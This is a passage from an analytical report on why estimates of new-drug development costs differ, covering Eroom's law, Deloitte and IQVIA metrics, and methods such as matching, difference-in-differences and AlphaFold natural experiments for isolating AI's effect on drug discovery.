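| Wouters and colleagues | $374 million | $1,032 million | $1,559 million |
| DiMasi and colleagues | – | $1,395 million | $2,558 million |
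| Deloitte | – | $2,671 million | – |

Two people who put the cost of a new drug at $200 million and $2 billion may agree about the facts, because the first is counting only direct spending on a successful drug and the second is counting all costs, including spending on failed drugs.

### Why full estimates still disagree

Even estimates that include all three costs range from under $1 billion to over $2.5 billion. Much of the gap comes from assumptions. Wouters and colleagues recalculated their average under different assumptions, using the same 63 drugs each time.

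| Assumption changed | Average cost per drug |
|---|---|
| None | $1,559 million |
| No cost of capital | $1,032 million |
| Cost of capital of 7% instead of 10.5% | $1,352 million |
| Success rates from BIO's 2016 study (9.6% from Phase I to approval) | $2,060 million |
| Separate success rates for each disease area | $2,307 million |
| Work before human trials makes up 42.9% of the total | $2,601 million |

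The last row uses DiMasi and colleagues' figure for the share of costs that comes from work before trials. This assumption alone closes more than four-fifths of the gap with their estimate of the cost per drug, which is $2.8 billion in the same prices. The true share is very uncertain because companies rarely assign early laboratory spending to a particular drug. Wouters and colleagues found a median share of 9.6% for the 19 drugs with direct data, but they think companies probably left out some early costs.

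A single wrong input can also change a cost estimate a lot. The first version of their study assumed that 35.1% of drugs entering Phase II win approval and gave a median cost of $985 million. Correcting the rate to 21.0% raised the median to $1,142 million. *Errors in source data for study of drug development costs* (2022) explains the correction, but the older figure still circulates.

Cost estimates also depend on which companies are studied. DiMasi and colleagues' data came from large companies that volunteered them in confidence, so outsiders can't check them. Wouters and colleagues used public filings, but these gave usable figures for only 63 of 355 new drugs, mostly from smaller companies. Wouters and colleagues suggest that small companies may operate at lower cost. But Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 biggest spenders paid 27% less than other companies for each month a patient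 spent in a trial. Large companies could still spend more per drug by running more or larger trials.

Averages are also sensitive to a few very expensive drugs. Mulcahy and colleagues' average was $1.31 billion, but their median was $708 million. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs, one for cancer and one for osteoporosis, reduced the average to $950 million but changed the median by less than 10%.

This variation makes an effect of AI very hard to detect. The standard deviation among the 38 drugs was $1.92 billion, larger than the average. Reliably detecting a 20% fall in average cost would take roughly 800 drugs from before the fall and 800 from after it, or about 16 years of US approvals on each side. Detecting a halving would take about 100 drugs on each side. Differences in method between studies can easily be larger than either effect, so analysts should not compare an old estimate from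 one team with a new estimate from another.

### Eroom's law

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs the FDA approves per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. Because the measure uses the industry's total spending, it doesn't require assigning costs to individual drugs. Jack Scannell and his colleagues named the law in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. DiMasi and colleagues found a similar trend in their estimates of the cost per drug, which had grown by 8.5% a year above inflation since their previous study, a rate that doubles the cost every eight and a half years.

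According to Scannell, drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending rose sharply. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that the industry spent $83 billion on research in 2019, about ten times its yearly spending in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. The FDA approved 48 novel drugs in 2019, or about 0.6 per billion dollars. With 20 to 30 approvals a year, the figure for the 1980s was about 2.4 to 3.6.

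Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem is that new drugs must compete with all the good old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.
- The "cautious regulator" problem is that each drug scandal leads to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax. The trend began in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.
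- The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit of adding staff and money when research goes badly. High profits made this affordable for decades.
- The "basic research–brute force bias" is too much faith that molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of molecules will produce drugs that work in people.

In a 2026 interview, Scannell told Lubroth that he still thinks these causes are broadly right for 1950 to 2010. He would now rename the second, because regulators mostly reflect what society expects of them, and few people would want to go back to the way researchers treated patients in 1950. He also thinks companies have become somewhat less inclined to throw money at problems since their returns began to fall around 2000.

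The decline in research efficiency seems to be over. Scannell said that efficiency has "bumped around flat" since 2010 and has not started to rise. The Century of Biology writes that he recently showed the decline continuing, but his own account should carry more weight. In his OECD essay, he describes a modest improvement after 2010 and links it partly to drugs for rare diseases. Each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the number of people helped per dollar may have fallen even if the number of drugs per dollar has held steady.

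AI can't be the reason the decline stopped, because almost no AI-discovered drugs had entered trials by 2010. The flat trend since then shows no sign that AI has raised the industry's output per dollar, though it is too early to expect a visible effect from recent tools.

### Why better tools did not make drugs cheaper

Several drug discovery tools improved greatly during the decades when efficiency fell. The cost of reading DNA dropped faster than the cost of computing. Researchers also became much better at working out the structure of proteins, screening molecules and modelling chemistry on computers. Cheaper and faster tools were therefore not enough to raise the number of new drugs per dollar.

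Efficiency might have fallen even further without these tools, so the decline doesn't prove they were useless. The Century of Biology notes that some advances clearly helped, such as using human genetics to choose targets. But a huge improvement in one step does little for the whole process if another step limits it. According to Scannell, the predictive validity of laboratory models is often what limits drug discovery. He asks what would make AI different from earlier tools such as DNA sequencing.

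Companies may need to reorganise before they benefit from AI. Scannell borrows an analogy from David Shaywitz about American factories, which at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity hardly changed. Large gains came only over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many AI drug companies are still at the first stage. If he is right, a lack of savings in 2026 is weak evidence about how much AI will eventually save.

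### Deloitte's 20% increase

Deloitte estimates that the average cost of developing a drug rose 20%, from $2,229 million in 2024 to $2,671 million in 2025, the highest figure since at least 2013. Deloitte compares research spending at 20 large companies with the number of drugs they have in late development, so its estimate can rise because spending goes up or because the number of drugs goes down.

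The number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6%. With spending unchanged, that would raise the cost per drug by 4.8%, or about 5 points of the 20% increase. Spending would have to have risen by about 14% to explain the rest. Seventeen of the 20 companies did spend more, but a 14% increase looks high given that the IQVIA Institute reports that research spending by large drug companies slowed in 2025.

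Part of the difference may come from how Deloitte averages costs across companies. If a company has spent $10 billion on four late-stage drugs and one of them fails, its cost per drug rises from $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion. That adds $42 million to the average for 20 companies. A few setbacks at companies with small pipelines could noticeably raise the average even if spending did not increase.

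Deloitte's method could also make faster development look more expensive. Suppose the same number of drugs enter late development each year, but AI cuts the time they spend there from four years to three. A quarter fewer drugs will be in late development at any time, so the cost per drug will seem to rise by a third. Deloitte includes trial times in its wider model, which may correct for some of this.

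According to Deloitte, the promise that AI would greatly cut the time and cost of development "has not yet been realised at scale". Deloitte blames companies for running separate pilot projects and advises them to build AI into the whole process. It sells advice on this kind of change, so it has an interest in both the explanation and the recommendation. But its observation that savings haven't appeared is consistent with the rising costs.

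Deloitte's figures might not show savings from AI, because large companies got 61% of their late-stage drugs from outside. If a small company uses AI to discover a drug cheaply and then sells it at the usual price, the buyer's costs stay the same. Scannell expects something similar elsewhere in the industry. If AI makes one step cheap, whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks may keep most of the gain. AI could even raise costs at first, since companies pay for software and data now but must wait years for the resulting drugs.

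### Rising returns and obesity drugs

Deloitte also reports that the companies' expected return on research rose from 5.9% to 7.0% in 2025, the third annual increase. This internal rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which forecast profits would just repay the research spending. At 7.0%, $100 million grows to $197 million in ten years.

The increase came from the same GLP-1 drugs that raised the forecast value of novel mechanisms. These drugs and their combinations account for an estimated 38% of the income that Deloitte expects from all late-stage drugs. Without them, the return fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. At 2.9% a year, $100 million would grow to $133 million in ten years.

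| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Average return without GLP-1 drugs | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Median company's return | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Average forecast peak sales per drug | $510 million | $598 million |
| Average forecast peak sales without GLP-1 drugs | $370 million | $353 million |

The typical company's return hardly changed. Returns rose mostly because analysts expect a few obesity drugs to sell extremely well, and those forecasts could fall if prices drop or competition grows. Higher returns therefore don't show that research became more efficient, with or without AI.

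### IQVIA's productivity index

IQVIA's Clinical Program Productivity Index combines how often programmes succeed, how complex their trials are and how long the trials take. It does not include costs. A higher number means better productivity. Roland (2025) reports a 7% rise, from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024, but the index was consistently above 15 until 2019.

A combined index can show when a gain in one area comes at the expense of another. For example, a company could shorten its trials by stopping them too early and then see more drugs fail. But the total can't show what caused a change, so an analyst looking for an effect of AI also needs its three parts. In 2024, for example, a higher success rate in Phase III outweighed longer trials.

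IQVIA's accounts of productivity in 2025 seem to conflict. In its summary of the 2026 report, the IQVIA Institute says improved productivity "was not sustained". Two months later, an IQVIA executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that the same report showed an improvement in 2025, driven by stronger late-stage results.

The summary is almost certainly right. According to Roland, success rates held steady in 2025, while IQVIA's figure for development time rose from 8.9 years to 10. If the index is inversely proportional to development time, that increase would reduce it from 11.7 to about 10.4. Trials became only slightly simpler, which is unlikely to have made up the difference. The executive probably described the previous year's improvement as if it had happened in 2025. The announcement of the 2025 report, *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, attributes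 a rise in productivity to higher Phase III success, but that report covers 2024. IQVIA could settle this by publishing the index for 2025.

### When cheaper discovery doesn't lower the cost per drug

AI has its clearest effects on discovery, but discovery is only part of the cost of a new drug. Sertkaya and Berger cite DiMasi and colleagues' finding that trials account for 69% of research costs, which leaves 31% for the work before trials. Halving the cost of that earlier work would reduce the total by about 15%. The saving would be 21% if the earlier work makes up 42.9% of the full cost, and less than 4% if it makes up 7% of direct spending, the share The Century of Biology cites.

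Even this saving may disappear if companies respond by starting more projects. Scannell expects cheaper research to set off gold rushes like the one in cancer, where high prices have drawn in so much money that many companies are pursuing the same few targets. The Century of Biology, written by a biotech investor, also predicts that more efficient discovery will attract more investment, but presents this as good news.

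In the following example, companies discover 100 candidates a year for $60 million each and test them all at an average of $140 million each. One in ten wins approval. AI then halves the cost of discovery to $30 million per candidate. The example leaves out the cost of capital.

| | Candidates discovered | Candidates tested | Total cost | Approvals | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | $20 billion | 10 | $2.0 billion |
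| A. Same number of projects | 100 | 100 | $17 billion | 10 | $1.7 billion |
| B. Twice as many candidates, same number tested | 200 | 100 | $20 billion | 10 | $2.0 billion |
| C. Twice as many candidates, all tested | 200 | 200 | $34 billion | 17 | $2.0 billion |
| D. Twice as many candidates, best half tested | 200 | 100 | $20 billion | 12 | $1.7 billion |

In case B, companies spend the savings on more candidates but can't afford more trials. They are no better at choosing which ones to test, so the extra candidates don't lead to more approvals and the cost per approval doesn't change. Case D is the same except that companies can tell which candidates are more promising. That raises the success rate from 10% to 12% and lowers the cost per approval by 17%.

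In case C, investors pay for trials of all 200 candidates. The extra 100 are a little weaker, so 7% of them succeed instead of 10%. The cost per approval is $2.0 billion, the same as before AI, but patients get 17 new drugs a year instead of 10. An analyst who looked only at the cost per drug would conclude that AI had achieved nothing in either B or C. Reporting the number of approvals and total spending alongside the cost per drug would show the difference.

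## Separating AI's contribution from other causes

Drug development would have changed between 2020 and 2026 even without AI. China became a major source of new drugs, trials recovered from the pandemic, and regulators gave more drugs a faster route to approval. Any difference between 2020 and 2026 includes the effects of these changes, so it can't all be attributed to AI. An estimate of AI's effect has to remove the effects of such confounders, which are factors other than AI that differ between the years or groups being compared and also affect the result.

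### What else changed

China is probably the largest rival to AI as an explanation for the growth in the number of drugs in development. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that companies were developing 7,149 drugs in China at the start of 2026, up from 2,590 in 2020. The world total grew by 5,203 over the same period, to 22,940. Without China, the world total would probably have grown much more slowly, though China's increase of 4,559 can't simply be subtracted from it because many drugs are in development in several countries.

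This growth raises the number of new candidates and launches, and it may also shorten average development times. Lloyd quotes an executive who attributes China's speed to AI, but also to its huge number of patients and a 30-day route for approving trials. These causes are hard to separate at a company like Insilico, which uses AI and tests rentosertib in China. China could also start to hold down world counts, since its pipeline's growth slowed from 15.1% to 1.5% in a year.

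Minikel and colleagues found that programmes with genetic support are much more likely to win approval, so better genetic evidence should raise success rates even without AI. Companies that invest in AI may buy genetic data at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

The shift to biological drugs, such as antibodies, vaccines and gene therapies, could raise or lower success rates. An antibody usually acts on little besides its target, which reduces some risks in Phase I, while many cell and gene therapies rely on newer, less proven methods. According to Lloyd, biological drugs made up 50.1% of the pipeline in January 2026, their first majority, compared with 15% thirty years earlier. They may have passed the halfway mark partly because Citeline, which publishes the count, was clearing out old records in a year when the number of synthetic small molecules fell by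 14%.

The pandemic also distorts trends in both directions. It disrupted ordinary trials, so measures of speed that start in 2021 or 2022 tend to improve as conditions return to normal. The gaps between trials have shortened since 2022, but some of this may just be recovery. Companies also developed COVID-19 vaccines and treatments unusually fast, so average development looks slower as these drop out of the figures. Lloyd counts 388 coronavirus drugs still in development, down from 491 a year earlier. Regulators issued no emergency authorisations in 2025, compared with 39 in 2021.

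Faster regulatory routes shorten development and bring some approvals forward. The number of drugs that received an expedited review status rose from 302 in 2023 to 512 in 2025. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that two trials have begun sending results to the FDA in real time, and that the agency planned a pilot programme for the summer of 2026. Two trials can't change an industry average, but a large programme could speed up development in the same years that AI tools spread. FDA staff also use an AI system called Elsa, so faster reviews could be partly due to AI, though not to AI in drug discovery.

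Companies have also been pruning their pipelines. Citeline's count of drugs in development fell 3.9% in the year to January 2026, but much of the drop came from Citeline clearing a backlog of inactive drugs, whose delayed removal had inflated the previous count. The number of preclinical drugs fell by 14%, while the number in each clinical phase rose. Lloyd thinks the true total has been fairly flat for a few years. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* notes that this would change only the date the slowdown began.

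Eight of the ten companies with the largest drug pipelines have fewer drugs in them than five years ago, and Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb have each cut theirs by more than a fifth. Dropping the weakest drugs before a trial raises the success rate of the rest even if discovery has not improved, while dropping drugs after a trial lowers the success rate for that phase.

### When easier targets look like an AI effect

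Comparing AI programmes with others from the same year removes much of the effect of these trends, but AI programmes may still look better only because they pursue known targets more often. Suppose drugs for known targets pass Phase I 75% of the time and drugs for new targets pass 50% of the time, whether or not AI helped to find them. If known targets make up 80 of 100 AI programmes but only 40 of 100 others, the pass rate is 70% for AI programmes and 60% for the others, even though AI has no effect.

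AI could even lower success rates and still appear to help. If it lowered both rates by 5 points, to 70% and 45%, AI programmes would pass 65% of the time, still 5 points more than other programmes.

The remedy is to compare success rates separately for known and new targets, then combine them using the same mix of targets for both groups. With the other programmes' mix of 40% known and 60% new targets, the harmful AI would have a success rate of 55%, compared with 60% without it.

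This correction makes the estimate less precise. The example has only 20 AI programmes with new targets, so their success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. If AI leads companies to choose safer targets, the corrected figure also leaves out that effect. The correction is needed to judge whether AI designs better molecules, but an analyst measuring AI's full effect on a company should also report the uncorrected figure.

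### Matched comparisons

An analyst can also match each AI programme with a similar one that did not use AI. A good match would involve the same disease, type of drug, kind of target and size of company, and would have entered the same phase in the same year. Matches soon run out. Five disease areas, two types of drug, two kinds of target, three company sizes and five years make 300 combinations, and the largest documented count includes only 60 AI-enabled drugs that have completed Phase I. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as better scientists or more patient investors.

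Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used matching to study AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes. They compared scientists who built on AlphaFold with similar structural biologists who had not, accounting for each group's earlier record. AlphaFold users published 2.5% more papers and submitted 45–49% more experimental protein structures to the main public archive. Patents were 23–34% more likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold.

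Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also studied other recent advances in structural biology, including some that did not use AI, and found gains in papers and patents similar to those associated with AlphaFold. AlphaFold may have helped about as much as other good new tools, or productive scientists may be quicker to adopt all of them. They say they can't fully separate these explanations.

Papers linked to AlphaFold were almost twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but the scientists who used it saw no significant increase in clinical citations across all their work. That could happen if they mostly used AlphaFold in papers that were already closer to medicine. Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the methods.

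*How Does AI Change Drug Development?*, a working paper by Kwon, Park and Lee presented at several conferences in 2025, used job advertisements to measure each drug company's use of AI and compared this with the number of trials the company started. It found no significant overall effect. Companies with more AI skills started more trials that refine earlier work, but not more trials of new drugs. The link was stronger for biological drugs than for small molecules. It was also stronger in early phases, with no link in Phase III.

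Job advertisements miss companies that license AI software or hire contractors. A company may start more trials without having better drugs. Companies may also hire AI staff because they are already expanding, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

An older study, *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Innovation*, found that AI led to more new compounds at the earliest stage but not to more FDA approvals, though it was probably too early for extra approvals to appear. The closely related *AI on Drugs* (2021) found that most of the benefit came from employees who knew both AI and drug discovery. Such people are rare, and the companies that attract them may have other advantages.

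### Difference-in-differences

A stronger design follows two groups over time. Suppose a company gives AI tools to some of its discovery projects and records the average time from project start to preclinical candidate.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with AI | 42 months | 24 months | −18 months |
| Other projects | 40 months | 34 months | −6 months |

The projects that didn't use the AI tools became six months faster, perhaps because of better laboratory equipment. If the AI projects would have improved by the same amount without the tools, AI accounts for the other 12 of the 18 months they gained. Comparing only the AI projects before and after would put AI's effect at 18 months, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would put it at 10.

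The estimate of 12 months depends on four assumptions:

- The two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. This fails if managers gave the tools to teams that were already improving faster.
- Nothing else changed for only one group. If the AI teams also received laboratory robots that saved five months, AI saved only seven.
- AI did not affect the other projects. If their chemists also used chatbots, part of their six-month gain came from AI and the estimate is too low. If the company moved its best chemists from those projects to the AI teams, the estimate is too high.
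- Each group contains the same kinds of projects before and after. This fails if the AI teams switch to easier targets, or if the analyst counts only recent projects that have already produced a candidate.

Analysts can partly test the first assumption by checking whether the groups followed parallel trends in earlier years. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) did this when it examined whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more with computer scientists, and found that the earlier trends were largely parallel. Such trends make the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because the groups might have diverged later for a reason other than AI.

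The estimate can also depend on whether the analyst measures change in months or in percentages. Suppose the AI projects started at 60 months and fell to 42, while the others started at 30 and fell to 24, an improvement of six months, or 20%. The same improvement in months would have brought the AI projects to 54 months without AI, and the same percentage improvement would have brought them to 48. The estimated saving from AI is therefore 12 months by the first method and 6 by the second. The two methods give nearly the same answer only if the groups start at similar levels.

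### The AlphaFold natural experiment

Managers usually decide which projects get AI, and their reasons may also affect the results. In a natural experiment, an outside event gives AI to some projects and not others for reasons unrelated to how well they would have done. The release of AlphaFold's predictions was close to a natural experiment. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, and within a year it had published more than 200 million. Scientists learned little about proteins whose structures they had already determined by experiment, but for the rest, the prediction was often the first structure they had.

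Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this difference to study 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Only about 8% of the proteins in their database had an experimental structure before the release. These solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the unsolved ones, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted, so they compared percentage growth. Before 2021, the number of papers grew at similar rates for the two groups. Afterwards, the number on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to solved ones, and by 35–40% in 2024 alone. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported the structures themselves.

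They also tested whether coronavirus research had distorted the results, but adding the virus's proteins back made no noticeable difference. AlphaFold's database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so they separately compared short unsolved proteins with and without a prediction. Those with a prediction gained far more papers. The estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so this test supports an increase but doesn't establish its size.

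Citations provide further, but limited, support. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than others to cite the main AlphaFold papers. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited them, so the rate for papers about unsolved proteins was no more than 3%. If AlphaFold caused the whole increase, most of the extra papers must have used it without citing it or built on other work that used it. Hill and Stein accept that scientists may cite AlphaFold too rarely. Another cause could also account for part of the increase.

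Even if AlphaFold caused the entire increase, that doesn't show that science became faster. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones. If AlphaFold leads them to write 10 papers about unsolved proteins instead of solved ones, the counts become 90 and 110. Papers on unsolved proteins have risen by 22% relative to the others, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein's comparison is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists studied, but much weaker evidence that they produced more.

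Hill and Stein used the same design to look for an effect on early drug research. They counted published laboratory tests of whether small molecules act on each protein, and found no significant shift towards unsolved proteins. The estimate is very uncertain, because only 1% of the proteins had any such test on record and drug companies keep much of this work private.

One explanation is that scientists had already solved the structures of the most useful targets. Hill and Stein doubt this, because as many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of their study, instead favours the explanation that companies wait for evidence that a protein matters in a disease before looking for drugs against it. Papers about the role of unsolved proteins in disease increased from about 2023, so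 drug research may follow. Innovation Growth Lab adds that five years may be too short to see applications, and that AlphaFold helps with only a small part of drug discovery.

AlphaFold also predicts some proteins much more confidently than others, and Mohnen and Gans (2026) used this difference in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured the share of amino acids that AlphaFold placed with high confidence, then tested whether laboratory work increased more for proteins with a larger share. Where the share was 100%, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase.

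These results seem to conflict with Hill and Stein, who found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed after 2021. Both can be right if laboratories moved their efforts from poorly covered proteins to well-covered ones. Confident predictions are also more common for proteins with many known relatives, and those proteins might have attracted more work anyway. Mohnen and Gans allowed for such differences, but only those they could measure.

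Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaFold leads scientists to more novel research. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins and found fewer structures with entirely new shapes, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared scientists and found that AlphaFold users worked on more unusual proteins. The two studies also define novelty differently. The comparison of proteins is somewhat more convincing because the scientists who adopted AlphaFold may have been more adventurous to begin with.

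### Random assignment

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence of AI's contribution. If a company decides by lottery which projects get an AI tool, the projects with and without it should otherwise differ only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded. A company that wants every team to have the tool eventually can use the lottery to decide who gets it first. The teams that get it a year later serve as the comparison group until then.

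Assigning AI to projects by lottery works badly if the same chemists work on several of them, because they will carry what they learn from the AI projects to the others. Assigning it to whole teams reduces this problem but requires more projects. If the time to reach a candidate has a standard deviation of 12 months, reliably detecting a 12-month saving takes about 16 projects in each group, a 6-month saving takes 63, and a 3-month saving takes about 250. If each team runs four projects that tend to take similar times, detecting a 6-month saving might take 100 projects, or 25 teams, in each group. Only the largest companies have that many teams, so smaller ones would have to run the experiment together.

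The analyst should keep every project in its original group, even if a team ignores the tool. Otherwise the teams that use AI most enthusiastically will skew the result.

Once every team has access to AI, no projects without it remain for comparison, but a company could still randomly give some teams more computing power, better training or a newer model. This would show the effect of additional AI, but not the effect of having AI at all.

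The main weakness of such experiments is that they are slow compared with AI development. A three-year experiment that starts in 2026 will end in 2029, when the tools it tested will be out of date and it will still be years too early to tell whether more drugs win approval. Experiments on shorter tasks, such as choosing trial sites, could give useful results within months.

### Where a real effect should appear first

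When no experiment is available, an analyst can test whether the pattern of change is consistent with AI being a cause. A real effect should appear first in the stages and types of drug where companies use AI most, and grow as they use it more.

Companies report using AI most in laboratory work and paperwork. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) describes AI speeding up research before human testing. In Medical Dialogues' *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive*, executives from AstraZeneca, Roche and Pfizer say AI could help their staff manage thousands of pages of regulatory documents. Novartis says AI let it choose sites for a 14,000-participant trial in a two-hour meeting instead of over four to six weeks, according to GxP News (2026).

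If these accounts are right, the times to reach a preclinical candidate and to start a trial should fall early, while steps that use little AI should change much less. If ethics committees also sped up by a similar amount, recovery from the pandemic or a change in the rules would be a better explanation than AI.

AlphaFold passes this kind of test because scientists' methods changed after its release, and changed most for the proteins where they most needed the tool. Scientists who work out a protein's structure with X-rays can save time by starting from a similar structure. Hill and Stein found that this shortcut used to be about 40 percentage points less common for proteins with no similar solved structure. The gap began to close only after AlphaFold's release and fell below 10 points by early 2024. By then, when scientists used the shortcut and reported their starting point, it was an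 AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures in this group, compared with about 10% of the others.

The evidence from drug companies fits the expected pattern less clearly. Kwon and colleagues found a link with AI only in earlier phases, as predicted. IQVIA (2026) also reports an effect on success rates at small companies built around AI, but not on overall speed. These companies use AI most heavily, but easier targets could produce the same pattern.

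Industry measures of the earliest stages of drug development did not increase in 2025. Lloyd counts 4,488 new drug candidates that year, slightly fewer than the 4,546 in 2024. Companies disclosed drugs for only 41 new protein targets, down from 72 in 2024 and the fewest since the series began in 2005. Lloyd writes that there is "scant evidence" that AI can yet replace or speed up the basic techniques of drug discovery. However, large companies rarely disclose drugs before human trials, so these counts may not yet include candidates and targets from the newest tools.

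Any effect of AI would appear much later in cancer drug approvals. Many AI-discovered drugs are for cancer, so a strong effect should eventually be easy to see there. Singhera and colleagues report that the FDA approved 16 new cancer drugs in 2025, within the 2018–2023 range of 11 to 19 a year, but it is too early to expect a rise.

An effect that grows with AI use isn't always caused by AI, because the best-run companies may adopt it fastest. A real effect can also shrink as a tool spreads. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* found that AlphaFold's effect on biologists' collaboration with computer scientists declined from 2022 to 2024. The proposed explanation is that easier versions of the software let biologists manage without that help.

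### Reading the measures together

Several measures considered together can rule out explanations that would fit any one measure alone. Suppose AI raises the number of drugs that enter Phase II from 100 to 150 a year. If the success rate stays at 30%, 45 drugs pass instead of 30, and patients should eventually benefit even though AI has not made any single drug more likely to work. If the rate falls to 20%, 30 drugs pass, the same number as before.

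| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More candidates, flat Phase II success | AI helps to design molecules but not to choose better targets | Whether companies can pay to test the extra drugs |
| More candidates, lower Phase II success | Companies are testing weaker drugs or trying harder diseases | Success rates for known and new targets |
| Higher Phase I success, flat Phase II success | Molecules are safer, or targets are more familiar | Phase I success for each kind of target |
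| Higher Phase II success, flat number of candidates | Companies are choosing better targets or patients, or pruning weak drugs | Programmes with and without genetic support |
| Faster discovery, flat total time | Trials are the bottleneck, or the faster projects are still in trials | Progress of drugs that entered trials in the same year |
| Faster trials with and without AI | Regulators, recovery from the pandemic or widely used trial software | Differences between countries and trial sites |
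| More approvals, flat early measures | Chance, faster review or discoveries from before AI | When the approved drugs entered trials |
| Higher returns, flat success and speed | A few very profitable drugs, such as those for obesity | Returns at the typical company |

The overall Phase II success rate can stay flat even when AI improves the odds for each kind of drug, because companies may also change the kinds they test. Suppose drugs for known targets pass Phase II 40% of the time, drugs for new targets pass 20% of the time, and companies test equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 30%. If AI raises these rates to 45% and 25%, and companies respond by taking more risk and devoting three-quarters of their programmes to new targets, the overall rate is still 30%.

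Testing more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of eight independent measures has a 5% chance of appearing to change when it hasn't, the chance that at least one will do so is about one in three. Before seeing the results, the analyst should therefore write down which measures AI ought to change, in what order and by roughly how much.
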